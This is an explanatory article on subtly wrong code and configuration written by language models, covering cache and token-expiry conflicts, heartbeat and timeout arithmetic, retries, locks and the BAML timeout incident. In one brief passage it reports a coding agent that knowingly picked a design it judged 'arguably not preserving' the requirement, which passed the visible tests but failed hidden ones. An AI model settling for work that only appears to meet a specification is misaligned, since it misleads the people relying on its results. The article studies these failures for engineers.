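# Code and configuration written by language models that looks right but is subtly wrong

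## What counts as code that looks right and is wrong?

Code written by a language model can parse, run and read well, and still do something other than what the system needs. Configuration files, which control settings such as how long a program waits, how much it stores and who can access it, can be wrong in the same way. These faults are silent errors, whereas a loud error is obvious because the code fails to compile or the program crashes on startup.

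A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, much of it source code, to continue whatever text it receives, so it can turn a plain English description into code. A coding agent runs a language model in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it has finished a task. Agents usually deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before a maintainer (a person responsible for the codebase) merges it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate, based on more than 120,000 code repositories, that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Infrastructure as code means files that describe servers, networks and permissions, which a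 tool such as Terraform or Kubernetes uses to build them.

### A login that outlives its token

Suppose a team asks a model to cut the traffic between its web service and its login server, and receives these six lines (an invented example):

```
login:
  token_lifetime_seconds: 300
  token_check: remote
  cache_check_results: true
  cache_lifetime_seconds: 3600
  cache_max_entries: 10000
```

When a user enters a correct password, the login server issues a token, a string that the user's browser attaches to every request. In this example, tokens expire after five minutes. The web service asks the login server whether each token is valid, then caches the reply (stores it locally) for an hour to avoid repeated network requests. Each duration looks sensible alone, but together they let the service keep accepting a token after it has expired.

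Suppose a user logs in at 12:00. The service checks the token at once and stores the reply until 13:00. The token expires at 12:05, but the service keeps using the stored reply instead of checking again, so the token works for 55 minutes too long. If the company dismisses the user at 12:01 and revokes the token, the token still works until 13:00. Nothing crashes, and honest users notice only that they log in less often.

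*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), a public standard, describes how a service queries a login server about a token. If the reply includes an expiry time, the service must not cache the reply beyond it. A condition like this, which two or more values must satisfy together, is called a constraint between settings. Lowering the cache lifetime to 240 seconds, below the token's 300, does not fix the problem. If a token issued at 12:00 is first checked at 12:04, the cache entry lasts until 12:08, three minutes after the token has expired. Whatever the cache lifetime, the program has to compare each entry with the expiry time of its own token.

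Human-maintained software has had the same fault. In Quarkus, a framework for Java programs, a cached token check stayed valid for as long as its cache entry did (sberyozkin, 2024, *Check expiry of the cached OIDC token introspections*). The fix proposed there covers only the framework's default cache, so teams that supply their own must handle expiry themselves. The same settings can therefore be harmless with one version of a program and dangerous with the previous one, and nobody could tell this from the settings file.

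### What each check can catch

A change usually passes six checks before it reaches users, though teams differ in the order of the middle ones and some leave a check out.

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Text that breaks the grammar of the language, such as a missing bracket | Any well-formed text, whatever its values |
| Type or schema check | A misspelt field, or a word where a number belongs | A permitted value that is wrong for this system, or two permitted values that conflict |
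| Tests | A wrong result on an input that someone thought to include | Inputs, waiting times and combinations that nobody included |
| Review | A misread request, a missing case, an odd design | Faults that depend on files or systems outside the change on the screen |
| Deployment | A crash at start-up, or a sudden rise in errors on the first few servers | Settings that the program reads only later, and effects too small to notice at that scale |
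| Real load | Harm that someone measures | Harm that nobody measures |

The login file passes all six checks. It is well formed and every value has the right type. A test that logs in and loads a page finishes in seconds, but the conflict takes five minutes to appear, so the Quarkus fix came with a test that shortens the token's life to three seconds. A reviewer sees two round numbers a few lines apart. On deployment, the service starts and the login server receives fewer queries, which was the purpose of the change. In real traffic, only someone who looks for expired tokens that still work would notice the fault.

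*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016) summarises a process for configuration changes that has much the same stages. Software first runs validators, which are rules that developers have written for particular settings. The change then goes through review, sandbox tests if it affects the products users see, and a canary release to a small part of the system. A tool reverses the release if the system's health declines. An article in ACM Queue on Facebook's practice recommends static validation to catch mistyped field names and strings used in place of integers, and adds that engineers can write validators for more detailed requirements. Such a validator could compare two settings, but only if someone had thought of the relation between them.

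A program can start without errors even when its configuration is wrong. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* found that between 14.0% and 93.2% of the reliability settings it examined in mature, widely used systems had no special code to check them at initialisation. A program may not read a setting for its failure handling until something fails.

A canary test can also miss a bad setting. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) describes an outage that began when an engineer raised a tracing rate from 0.0 to 1.0. The engineer expected the service to record every request from internal users, but because of a subtlety in the code, it recorded requests from all users. On the small test cluster, the engineer's team saw a slight increase in logging traffic to a database and judged it harmless. In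 production, the same setting overloaded the web servers and the databases behind them.

Faulty code can pass every stage of review and testing. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, so that a session idle for more than an hour would drop its older reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made it drop the reasoning on every later turn too, and users found the agent forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic does not say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code, so the incident is evidence that these checks can miss a bug, but little evidence about the code models write.

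Review, moreover, may never take place. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of pull requests from agents have no recorded human review.

### Silent and loud errors

An error is loud if the parser, the type check or the first run exposes it without anyone looking for it. Silent errors get past these and surface only in a test of the affected behaviour, in a careful review or in use, if at all. Whether an error is loud or silent therefore depends on the project as well as the error itself. For example, a string in place of a number is loud where a schema forbids it, but may be silent in a loosely typed file.

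Calls to functions or libraries that do not exist are a common complaint among developers, but most of them do not count as code that looks right and is wrong, because they produce an error as soon as they run. The programmer Simon Willison considers them the least harmful mistakes a model makes in code, since a person or an agent can see the error and correct it. He sees the real risk in mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches straight away (*Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, 2025). An invented function can still be a silent error if the line that calls it rarely runs. In a language such as Python, for example, a call inside a rarely used error handler stays hidden until the error it handles occurs.

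Error statistics depend on whether a study counts silent errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models in four programming languages, but left out programs that ran and gave a wrong answer, so its total is almost no guide to how common silent errors are. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" for a repair that passes its tests but leaves the code insecure. It confirmed 170 such cases in 1,030 runs of coding agents on security tasks, or about one run in six. Because the setting was chosen for security flaws, that share does not carry over to ordinary programming.

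### Three ways of being wrong

Some code does not meet the stated requirements. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed, which would have met the requirement. It then chose a different design, which it described in its written reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 evaluation tests. It would have passed a test suite that lacked those two.

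Other output follows the request but breaks a requirement that nobody wrote down. The login file is an example, since the team asked for less traffic and said nothing about expired tokens. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats a requirement as explicit if an auditor can quote a clause of the task that states it, and as implicit otherwise. The method also distinguishes incidental behaviour, which the reference solution happens to have but the task does not require. Code that differs from the reference only in incidental behaviour is not at fault.

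How often models miss unstated requirements depends heavily on what one counts as a requirement. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, took 49 small programming problems, removed some constraints from each description and kept those constraints as hidden tests. Their intent violation rate is the share of solutions that fail at least one hidden test, among those that pass the stated test, averaged over the problems:

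intent violation rate = (solutions that pass the stated test and fail a hidden one) ÷ (solutions that pass the stated test)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the stated tests 94.3% of the time and had a violation rate of 54.5%, while GPT-4.1 passed 92.7% of the time and had a violation rate of 63.5%. There were too few problems to show a statistically significant difference between the two models. On nearly every problem, a model's solutions either all broke the hidden constraint or all met it, so the violations had little to do with chance in the sampling.

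Only some of the hidden constraints were fair to expect. One problem asked for the unique elements of a list, and the hidden test required them to be sorted. Another asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case, and the hidden test required a string without letters to be returned reversed, which no programmer would guess. The high rates therefore reflect gaps in the short prompts at least as much as weakness in the models. They still show that passing the stated tests is poor evidence that code meets the hidden constraints.

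Even an exact request can leave some of the required behavior unspecified. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, the security firm Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a one-line C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three returned the obvious translation without mentioning that C leaves the result undefined when the number grows too large for its type, whereas Python produces a bigger number. Whether the translation is wrong depends on whether anything else relied on how the C function behaved at that limit.

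Finally, code can work today and fail later under load or when part of the system breaks. Hu and colleagues measured an example in the database MySQL, where the setting `autocommit` makes every statement its own transaction. Turning it on made little difference to speed when most operations were reads, but made performance six times worse when most were insertions. Timeouts and other timing settings often fail this way, because they matter most when a machine is slow or unreachable.

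### Models and people

People make all of these errors too, and did so long before language models wrote code. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations. Depending on the system, only 38.1% to 53.7% of the mistakes in setting parameters broke a format or other clear rule, and 12.2% to 29.7% were inconsistencies between the values of different parameters. At Facebook, according to a report that Hu and colleagues cite, more than half of the misconfigurations behind high-impact incidents in one three-month period were subtle and valid. Finding silent errors in a model's code therefore proves little unless we also know whether models make them more often than people do, in different forms, or in ways that are harder to notice.

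Three studies of GitHub pull requests disagree on how often coding agents' changes are faulty compared with people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a later pull request repaired the specific change within 30 days for 3.68% of merged agent changes and 2.34% of merged human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts over 90 days and found that rates varied widely between products, with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin, compared with 11.5% for people. The human changes came from 810 repositories and the agents' from 2,807, so differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent changes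 with as many human ones in Python projects and found that agents were about as likely as people to introduce bugs, or less likely.

All three studies draw on the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, and on agents from 2025 or earlier. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may keep the hard ones for themselves. More importantly, none of the studies counts silent errors. A repair or a revert may address a fault that was obvious from the start, and errors that nobody has found are missing from the data.

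There is less evidence on the form these errors take. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed method for inspecting AI-written code, asserts that such code "fails quietly" in a way and at a rate that human code does not. It says the code catches an error and discards it, or returns a value that implies success where it should stop. The paper bases this on engineers' experience and gives no count. A small survey in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) suggests otherwise. Its 34 respondents, who were practitioners and researchers, found most bugs in model-written code easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which resembled the mistakes developers make themselves.

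Willison observes that code from a model usually has good variable names, convincing comments and a logical structure, which can lull a reader into trusting it. Untidy code from a human author is sometimes a sign of hasty thinking, and a model's fluency removes that warning. Trail of Bits describes a case in which its tool Vendetect, which searches for copied code, crashed on a developer's files. The developer turned to Claude, which attributed the crash to a recursive function and submitted a detailed bug report with an extensive rewrite. The reviewer had written the original function and still found the diagnosis plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect then produced empty output. The function had been correct, and the crash had come from two file names that differed only in capitalization. The reviewer found that the rewrite had replaced the crash with a silent failure by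 running the tool and its tests.

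## How can a timeout and a heartbeat each look sensible and be wrong together?

Programs that run on several machines need a way to notice when one of them has stopped. The usual way is a heartbeat, a short message that one program sends another at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The heartbeat interval is the time between two such messages. The timeout is how long the receiver waits for one before it treats the sender as failed. Both are plain numbers, often on neighbouring lines:

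```
heartbeat_interval_seconds: 10
heartbeat_timeout_seconds: 30
```

A thirty-second timeout is too short on a network that sometimes drops two messages in a row, even though it appears to leave room for three heartbeats.

### How long a healthy sender can be silent

The receiver restarts its timer whenever a heartbeat arrives, so the number that matters is the longest gap between two arrivals while the sender is healthy. Let h be the interval, k the largest number of heartbeats that the network loses in a row, and J the difference between the slowest and the fastest delivery. The worst gap begins with a heartbeat that arrives as fast as possible. The next k never arrive. The one after them leaves the sender (k + 1)h seconds after the first and spends J seconds longer on the way. The timeout T therefore has to satisfy

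T > (k + 1)h + J

The fastest delivery time drops out of the formula, because it delays both heartbeats equally. With h = 10 seconds, k = 2 and J = 2 seconds, a healthy sender can be silent for 3 × 10 + 2 = 32 seconds. If the fastest delivery takes 0.1 seconds, the worst case runs like this:

| Heartbeat leaves at | Fate | Arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Fast delivery | 0.1 s |
| 10.0 s | Lost | – |
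| 20.0 s | Lost | – |
| 30.0 s | Slow delivery | 32.1 s |

The timer that started at 0.1 seconds runs out at 30.1. The fourth heartbeat has been sent by then but hasn't arrived, so the receiver marks a working machine as dead and may hand its job to another.

"Three heartbeats" is a miscount. Thirty seconds covers three intervals, so after two lost heartbeats the next one is due just as the timeout expires. If it takes longer to deliver than the last heartbeat received, the gap exceeds 30 seconds and the timeout fails. If delays vary at random, that happens about half the time. A 30-second timeout reliably survives one lost heartbeat, which needs only 22 seconds.

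Such a fault can stay hidden for a long time. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats independently, a machine that sends 8,640 a day has a false alarm roughly every 2.3 days. A ten-minute test of that machine has about a 0.3% chance of showing the fault, while a fleet of 100 machines has about 43 false alarms a day. Real losses often come in clusters, which makes long runs of lost heartbeats more common than they would be if losses were independent.

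The delay J includes time lost at the sender as well as in the network. NVFlare is a framework that trains models across several sites, and its *Timeout Troubleshooting Guide* lists long-running training that blocks the heartbeat thread as a common cause of heartbeat timeouts. The sender is still working, but its heartbeat leaves late. The configuration file usually contains neither k nor J, so neither a person nor a model can tell from the timeout and heartbeat interval alone whether they are compatible.

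### The price of a long timeout

A timeout of 300 seconds would end the false alarms but delay the detection of real failures. If a machine fails just after sending a heartbeat, the system doesn't detect the failure until the whole timeout has passed. If it fails just before the next heartbeat is due, the wait is one interval shorter. Ignoring delivery times, a 33-second timeout detects a failure after 23 to 33 seconds, while a 300-second timeout can let requests go to a dead machine for five minutes.

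So the timeout has an upper limit as well, the longest delay D that the system can accept before it reacts:

(k + 1)h + J < T ≤ D

If the system must react within 20 seconds, no timeout works with a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds, because the timeout would have to be longer than 32 seconds. Someone who sees false alarms in such a system and changes only the timeout cannot fix it. The interval has to be below (20 − 2) ÷ 3 = 6 seconds. With an interval of 5 seconds, any timeout above 17 and up to 20 seconds works, but the system sends twice as many messages.

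The database etcd, which keeps copies of critical data on several machines, has a published rule for this choice. One member of an etcd cluster, the leader, sends heartbeats to the others. A follower that receives none for the length of the election timeout tries to become leader. etcd's *Tuning* bases both settings on the round-trip time, which is how long a message and its reply take between two members. The heartbeat interval should be about 0.5 to 1.5 times the round-trip time, and the election timeout at least 10 times the round-trip time. The defaults are 100 milliseconds for the heartbeat interval and 1,000 for the election timeout. By the formula above, these tolerate eight lost heartbeats in a row as long as delays vary by less than 100 milliseconds.

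Those defaults suit a local network. etcd puts the round trip between the United States and Japan at 350 to 400 milliseconds, so the ten-times rule gives a minimum election timeout of 3.5 to 4 seconds, and the default of 1 second is too short. A configuration that works on one cluster can therefore be wrong when copied unchanged to another. The ten-times rule is also not enough on its own. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, it gives a minimum election timeout of 100 milliseconds, which equals the default heartbeat interval. Anyone who lowers the timeout that far has to lower the interval too.

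Canonical's *How to tune etcd settings* describes the same trade-off. On a slow network, the defaults can trigger needless elections, but a longer timeout can delay recovery when a leader really fails. OpenDev's *Increase etcd timeouts* raises the heartbeat interval to 500 milliseconds and the election timeout to 5,000 milliseconds so that etcd tolerates slow networks and disks. A comment beside the values explains that detecting a leader failure will take longer, so the next person to edit the file can see this drawback and that the two values belong together.

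### People get the relation wrong too

Apache Flink, a framework for processing streams of data, checks its heartbeat interval and timeout against each other. In version 1.7.2, a user with a bad configuration received the error message "The heartbeat timeout should be larger or equal than the heartbeat timeout". The user reported the mistake as issue 12009 and suggested "The heartbeat interval should be larger or equal than the heartbeat timeout", which is also wrong because it reverses the two settings. If the interval were longer than the timeout, the receiver would declare a failure between every two heartbeats. The project has since closed the issue as fixed.

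Even the right way round, a rule that the timeout must be "larger or equal" to the heartbeat interval is too weak. If the two are equal, the timeout fails as soon as one heartbeat takes slightly longer than the one before it. NVFlare's guide has a similar rule, that the interval must be less than the timeout. Its example, an interval of 10 seconds and a timeout of 300, satisfies the full inequality with plenty of room. But an interval of 299 seconds with a timeout of 300 would also satisfy the guide's rule, and would fail on the first lost message.

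The two values can also be on different machines. *When your software is configured by a monkey*, a blog post from January 2018, describes a test run of the database RavenDB in which one node had a consensus timeout of 300 milliseconds and another had one of a minute. RavenDB sets the heartbeat interval to a third of this timeout, so each node's own file was consistent. But the node with the one-minute timeout sent a heartbeat every 20 seconds, and the other node treated it as down after 300 milliseconds without one.

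When the fast node then queried the slow one directly, the slow node reported no problems, so the cluster had two contradictory reports about the same machine. The fault appeared only when the cluster was idle, because RavenDB does not wait for the timeout during other activity. The post contrasts this silent error with a mismatch in security certificates, a loud error that breaks things so visibly that someone fixes it quickly. RavenDB now checks that the timeout value is the same on every node. etcd's documentation also calls for the same value on every node and warns that different values may disrupt the cluster.

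### Retries inside a deadline

Heartbeats are one case of a more general problem, where one duration must fit inside another. A shop's website might call a payment service up to three times, allowing 10 seconds per attempt and waiting 1 second after the first attempt and 2 seconds after the second. Engineers call these growing waits backoff. They often add jitter, a random variation that keeps many clients from retrying at the same moment, though *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) found it in only one of 113 production configurations.

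The total is 10 + 1 + 10 + 2 + 10 = 33 seconds. For n attempts of length a, the limit on the whole operation has to exceed

n × a + the sum of the waits

Suppose a different file limits the whole operation to 30 seconds, which seems generous when each attempt is limited to 10. The third attempt starts at 23 seconds, so the outer limit ends it after 7. If the payment service takes 8 seconds, the website reports a failure at second 30 and the payment goes through at second 31. The customer then tries again and pays twice. An outer limit of 35 seconds would leave enough time for all three attempts. So would limiting each attempt to 8 seconds, which brings the total to 27. Making only two attempts would bring it to 21.

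A timeout means only that no reply came in time. The request may never have arrived, or it may have taken full effect. In August 2026, a developer on Habr, a site for programmers, described testing AI-generated code that activated a subscription when a payment provider reported a payment. The code worked in a local test. Then the same report arrived twice, which happens when the receiver updates its database but crashes before it can reply, and the sender tries again. According to the developer, the code handled a request correctly but didn't account for the possibility that it had already handled that request. This is one person's account of a few experiments, and it gives no counts.

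The name of a setting may not reveal whether it limits one attempt or the whole operation. In BAML, a toolkit for calling language models, `request_timeout_ms` limits the "total time" of a request. *Configuring Timeouts*, from Boundary, the company that makes BAML, explains that each retry gets the full limit again, so a call with a 30-second limit and three retries can take more than two minutes. A caller who thought the setting covered the whole operation, and put a 60-second limit around it, would cut off most of the retries.

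Two NVFlare settings can lead to the opposite mistake. One closes a connection after it has stalled for 75 seconds, and the other requires three consecutive checks to confirm the stall. The checks run every 5 seconds, so the connection closes after about 75 to 90 seconds, not the 225 seconds you get by multiplying the two settings. NVFlare's guide recommends setting any surrounding timeout above 90 seconds plus a margin, and gives 300 seconds as an example.

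Retrying in several layers makes the problem worse. If service A calls B, B calls C, and both callers try three times, C can receive nine times its normal traffic, as Mehan and Saluja point out. A also gives up on B after 10 seconds, although B's three attempts can take up to 33. One remedy is to retry in only one layer. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) does this for programs that call language models by setting the surrounding framework's retries to zero and its timeout to ten minutes, far above the paper's own 3-second limit.

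### When the second attempt comes hours later

Payment providers avoid charging twice for a repeated request by using an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to the request so that the provider can recognise a repeat. Providers store these keys for a limited time, which has to exceed the longest possible time between the first attempt and the last repeat. That gap can be much longer than one would expect from any retry setting.

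*The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (Sharma, 2026) works this out for payment pipelines, which read a stream of orders and charge for each. A pipeline saves its position at regular checkpoints, and after a crash it reprocesses everything since the last one. The maximum age of an order when it is reprocessed is the sum of the checkpoint interval, the minimum pause between checkpoints, the longest time the program may stay down, the restart delay, the time needed to clear the backlog, and the lateness of the data source. Some of these values are in the program's configuration, one is in the job's definition, and the longest downtime is, at best, in the operators' written instructions. The key's lifetime is in the provider's documentation.

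In Sharma's worked example, the program saves a checkpoint every minute, takes 30 seconds to restart and may be down for 45 minutes. An order can be about 1.5 hours old when the program reaches it again, well within the provider's 24 hours. The transaction timeout, however, is too short for the outage. The program writes its results to Kafka, a system that stores and passes on messages, in transactions that Kafka abandons after 15 minutes. To survive the outage, a transaction would have to last 1 + 45 + 0.5 = 46.5 minutes. Raising the program's timeout alone does not work, because Kafka by default rejects any transaction timeout above 15 minutes. The team has to plan for shorter outages, raise Kafka's limit for every program that uses it, or do without transactions.

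Sharma generated 630 pipelines, most of them with a planted fault, and wrote a program to check them. No single file was enough to reveal more than 35 of the 305 problems with durations. Simulated crashes exposed 15% of these problems when the outage lasted five minutes, and all of them only when it lasted 12 hours. These figures show how widely the evidence is scattered and how long a simulated outage has to last, but because Sharma planted the faults, they do not show how often real pipelines have such faults or how often a language model would write one.

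### A lock shorter than the job

A lock lets only one worker at a time do a job, such as sending the month's invoices. When the workers run on different machines, the lock normally expires by itself so that a crashed worker doesn't block the job forever. If the lock lasts 30 seconds and the job takes 45, worker A's lock expires while A is still sending invoices, and worker B takes the lock and starts on the same ones. At 45 seconds, A finishes and releases the lock. If the release doesn't check who holds the lock, it removes B's, and a third worker can start while B has 30 seconds of work left.

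With ten invoices in a test database, the job takes a second or two and the lock works. It may keep working for months, until the customer list grows enough that the job takes more than 30 seconds.

A ten-minute lock would cover the job, but after a crash nobody could resume the work until the lock expired. A shorter lock avoids that long wait if the worker renews it while it runs. Each renewal then acts as a heartbeat, with the life of the lock as its timeout, so the first inequality applies again. To tolerate two lost renewals in a row and 2 seconds of variation, a worker with a 30-second lock has to renew more often than every 9.3 seconds. Renewing every 10 seconds, or "three times per lock", repeats the miscount from the start of this section.

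JetStream, the storage component of the message system NATS, has a similar time limit. It hands a message to a program and by default waits 30 seconds for an acknowledgement. If none comes, it delivers the message again, even if the first program is still working on it. Das (2026), in *Configuration-Induced Delivery Failures in NATS JetStream*, notes that the application's logs show no error and that operators discover the problem from duplicated effects downstream. A program with long jobs can prevent this redelivery by sending progress messages, which restart the wait.

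Das searched GitHub for projects that configure these settings and examined a random sample of 89. In 41 of them (46%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 57%), the wait was 30 seconds or less and the code sent no progress messages. Each of these projects has a fault only if some of its jobs outlast the wait, and the count does not take into account how long the jobs take. Das also did not separate human-written code from model-written code.

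### How common are timing faults?

Timing faults were familiar long before language models wrote code. He, Dai and Gu (2021) report in *TFix+* that 78% of the real timeout bugs in their earlier study came from a missing or misused timeout, such as one set too short or too long. Hadoop's file system, for example, allowed 60 seconds to copy an index of its files to a second machine. When the index grew too large or the network too busy, the copy could not finish in time, and every retry failed at the same limit. In the database HBase, a timeout set to the largest number the field could hold left clients waiting for about 24 days after a server failed. The 78% is a share of known timeout bugs, so it does not measure how common such bugs are among all faults, or how many of them involved two conflicting settings.

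Conflicts between settings appear in records of outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) attributes 24.5% of the incidents it examined to configuration. Configuration updates account for 6.4% of all incidents, including cases where a change in one component no longer fitted the settings of another. The study covers services that run AI models, and its figures are not about configuration written by models.

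No published study appears to measure how often language models set timing values that contradict each other. The counts by Das and by Mehan and Saluja come from public code of unknown authorship, and Sharma's come from planted faults. We therefore don't know whether models make this mistake more or less often than people.

The only evidence from code attributed to models is individual cases. *Missing Network Timeout*, an entry in one person's catalogue of faults in AI-written code, lists calls that can wait forever because they have no timeout. One project has six such calls in a single file. Another has four, although two neighbouring files set a timeout correctly. The catalogue gives no rates, and its attribution of the code to models rests on hints such as contributors' names. *Missing Network Timeout* also notes that people constantly leave out timeouts.

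### The BAML timeouts of October 2025

The fullest account of a timing fault in largely AI-written code is Boundary's post-mortem, *A cautionary tale on vibes*. In it, Hale describes how version 0.212.0 of BAML introduced strict timeouts that its developers had not intended. The post-mortem omits the year, but Boundary's *Changelog* dates the release to October 2025.

On 10 October an engineer began writing documentation and code for a new feature that would let users configure timeouts. Four days later two colleagues started over to demonstrate vibe coding, which means letting a model write most of the code and reading little of it. On 18 October the first engineer took over, finished and merged this second version. According to Hale, both versions were largely vibe-coded. The release went out on 28 October according to Hale, or 27 October according to the changelog.

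On 5 November a user reported that some requests were returning empty replies with no error. The team suspected the timeouts and found that the new code applied a 30-second limit even when the user had not asked for one. The engineer who had merged the code had lost track of which features belonged to which of the two versions, and was surprised that a default existed. The same day, the team raised the default to five minutes, fixed the code that discarded the error, and released version 0.213.0.

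Two faults had combined. The default timeout of 30 seconds was too short for ordinary use, because a language model can take longer than that to write a long answer. The code also discarded the timeout error, so a program that used BAML received an empty answer and carried on. If BAML had reported each timeout as an error, users would have known at once that something had cut off their requests.

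The failure occurred only with streaming, where the reply arrives piece by piece. Streaming needs two limits. BAML's idle timeout limits the silence between pieces, so each piece acts as a heartbeat, while the request timeout limits the time for the whole reply. A reply that arrives steadily for 40 seconds stays within the idle timeout but exceeds a 30-second request timeout. The team had tests for request timeouts and for streaming, but none for a request timeout during streaming. Hale adds that timeouts are awkward to test because nobody wants a 30-second step, let alone a five-minute one, in a test suite that runs on every change.

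It is hard to tell how much of this the model caused. Hale does not say whether a model or a person chose the 30 seconds, or who wrote the lines that discarded the error. The confusion about the default came from two parallel versions and a handover between people, which could also have misled a team that wrote all its code by hand. Hale names vibe coding as one of four or five independent risks that combined, and says reviewers easily lose attention when reading such code.

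Boundary still uses AI-written components, but it now wants one engineer to be responsible for each risky feature from start to finish, and a couple of rounds of review for AI-written changes to the core of BAML. Hale also proposes judging the timeout tests against a grid of six cases, one of which contained the October 2025 fault. The grid covers request, idle and total timeouts, each for both complete and streamed replies.

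## Which errors recur in code written by models?

One incident, such as the BAML timeouts, cannot show which mistakes are typical. The widest collection of evidence is the survey by Gao and colleagues, first released in December 2025. Its revised version covers 126 peer-reviewed studies up to June 2026 and sorts the bugs they report into six categories.

| Category | Studies that report it | Example |
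|---|---|---|
| Functional | 83% | A calculation that starts from the wrong value |
| Stability | 59% | Slow code, or poor handling of errors |
| Syntax | 48% | A missing closing bracket |
| System | 29% | Reading past the end of a file |
| Test | 9% | A test that passes although the code is wrong |
| Unspecified | 7% | A bug that the study names but does not explain |

The table gives the share of studies that found each type of error, so it does not show which errors models make most often. A study that found 500 missing brackets and one logic error would count once under syntax errors and once under functional errors.

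The categories also mix silent errors with errors that cause visible failures. In one of the survey's functional examples, OpenAI's early model Codex wrote a function to find the fewest changes that make a list alternate between two numbers. For the list 1, 2, which already alternates, the function returns 1 instead of 0 and raises no error. In another, GPT-3.5 wrote a check on whether a dictionary's keys are all in the same case, and the program crashes when it reaches a numeric key. The stability category is broader still, because its most common entries are maintainability problems such as unused function parameters. Configuration is only a subcategory of system bugs, and the survey's example is a wrong file path, which fails immediately.

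Most of this evidence comes from older models. GPT models appear in 108 of the 126 studies, and the newest in the survey's comparison of GPT generations is GPT-4o, from 2024. Only one study examined Claude Code. Gao and colleagues report that simple mistakes become rarer and logic errors more prominent in newer GPT models, but they warn that researchers have studied some models far more than others.

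### Counting only what crashes

*Unreliable in Practice?*, an August 2026 study, tested models on 1,651 programming-contest problems and recorded 86,726 loud errors. Of these, 52,669 kept the program from compiling and 34,057 occurred while it ran. Missing imports and mismatched types caused most of the compilation errors, and the most common runtime error was an attempt to use a position outside a list.

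The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small. Four are open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the others are GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. With a plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b produced 102 compilation errors in C++, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced 2,486. One model's error counts therefore don't reliably predict another's, even within the same study.

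The study leaves out wrong answers, so it probably misses many Java, C and C++ programs in which a number grew too large for its type. With a plain prompt, this overflow caused 2,508 failures in Rust, compared with 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++. Rust checks for overflow in debug builds and stops the program, while the other three languages normally carry on with a wrong number. In Java, for example, adding 1 to the largest ordinary integer gives −2,147,483,648.

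The study also found that when a model received the error message from a failed run and tried again, the new program ran but gave a wrong answer in 20% to 34% of cases, depending on the type of error. It was correct in only 4% to 10%. The contest's tests exposed the wrong answers, but a developer who checked only that the program no longer crashed would have accepted them, as nearly happened with the rewrite of Vendetect.

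### The same wrong fix on every run

A model that fails a coding task may fail it on every run, which suggests that its errors are not random. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects with tests for each fix. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 runs, but only 44% of the fixes passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, it submitted a fix every time and every one failed. The same happened on 33 tasks with Llama 4 Maverick, 7 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

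For almost every task, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed. Mehta concludes that the model misreads the bug report in the same way each time, and cites as evidence that the failed fixes for one task resemble each other far more than fixes for different tasks do. That comparison is weak, because any two fixes for the same bug are likely to touch the same file and use the same names. The all-or-nothing results are better evidence, and they mean a team cannot treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign that a fix is right.

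Mehta calls these failures silent because someone who sees only that the agent has finished would notice nothing wrong. The projects' tests caught them, but the people who wrote those tests already knew the correct fix.

In another experiment, Mehta repaired the code first and then gave the models the old bug report. The right response was to change nothing, but the agent edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model.

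None of these studies counts the more specific patterns that developers describe, such as a skipped rate limit or a lock that protects nothing. The evidence for those patterns consists of incidents and a few indirect measurements.

### A word that changes while code moves

In July 2025, sketch.dev, the site of a coding agent, had an outage after a model reorganised some of its code. As Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) describes it, the model moved a block of code from one file to another and changed the word `break` to `continue` on the way. Both words are valid inside a loop, but `break` leaves the loop and `continue` starts its next round. This sketch, which is not the company's code, shows how much depends on the difference:

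```
while True:
    try:
        page = fetch(cursor)
    except FetchError as err:
        log(err)
        continue          # was: break
    save(page.items)
    if page.next is None:
        break
    cursor = page.next
```

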